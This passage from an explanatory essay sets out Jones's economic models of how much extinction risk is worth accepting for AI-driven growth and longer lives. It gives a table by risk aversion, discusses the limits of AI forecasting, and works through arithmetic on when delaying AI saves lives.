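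AI-assisted forecasting would address the other half of the dilemma by revealing harm earlier. A forecasting system can learn quickly from questions whose answers are known within days, such as how many people will catch flu next week. It has much less to learn from when a technology has no precedent. Even an accurate system would raise many false alarms. Suppose ten of every 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and the system flags nine of those ten along with a tenth of the harmless ones. It would flag 108 technologies, and only one in 12 of them would be seriously harmful.

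A weak warning like that would be a good reason for a short trial or a temporary licence, but a poor reason for a ban. Forecasting therefore works best with reversible steps, because officials can act on weak warnings if a mistake would do little harm.

### Is faster growth worth the risk?

Growth could save and improve a great many lives, so the risk a society should accept depends on how much the growth is worth. Jones built a simple model of this choice. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, six times what that person consumes in a year. If AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption a year. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should not start.

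As people get richer, their lives become worth more relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI. The timing depends on their risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People would then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and well-being has a ceiling. People would then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction to become 57% richer.

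Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk and also allows AI to lengthen lives. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. A "singularity" here means that consumption becomes infinite immediately, and the last two columns assume that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the deaths | Singularity and half the deaths |
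|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For anyone with a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit. The model sets no such limit on the gains from longer life. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. A steady benefit is then worth a third more, which alone justifies a risk of up to 25%.

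*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that people with a risk aversion above 1 should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Economists usually assume a value above 1, and Jones finds lower values unappealing because they would justify any gamble short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. How much risk to accept therefore depends mostly on how much AI could improve health. In his model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy to 200 years, but treatments that did this would have to go through the slow trials that AI can do little to shorten. If they took decades to arrive, they would justify less risk.

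Without health gains, people who care more about future generations should accept less risk, and the acceptable risk approaches zero if their discount rate is low enough. But if AI also halves deaths, Jones finds that they should accept a risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result comes partly from holding birth rates constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies at most a 50% risk.

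Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because it also ends everything people have built, should accept less risk than the table suggests.

Jones leaves out the possibility that governments could spend money on safety or wait until the danger is lower. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to pauses, and its corrected results from August 2025 include cases where pausing is best.

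The numbers in Jones's model show roughly when delaying AI is worthwhile. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay means that an additional 0.5% of the population dies, or about 40 million people worldwide. The delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, while counting lost consumption would weaken it. If a year of safety research would reduce the risk by a tenth, waiting is worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 10%, but not for someone who puts it at 1%.

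Waiting does less harm if a government can delay the dangerous work without delaying medical progress. During the wait that Amodei proposes, for example, hospitals and drug researchers could keep using the models they already had. If those models could deliver half of the health gains, a year's delay would lead to about 20 million deaths instead of 40 million, and lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would be enough to justify it.
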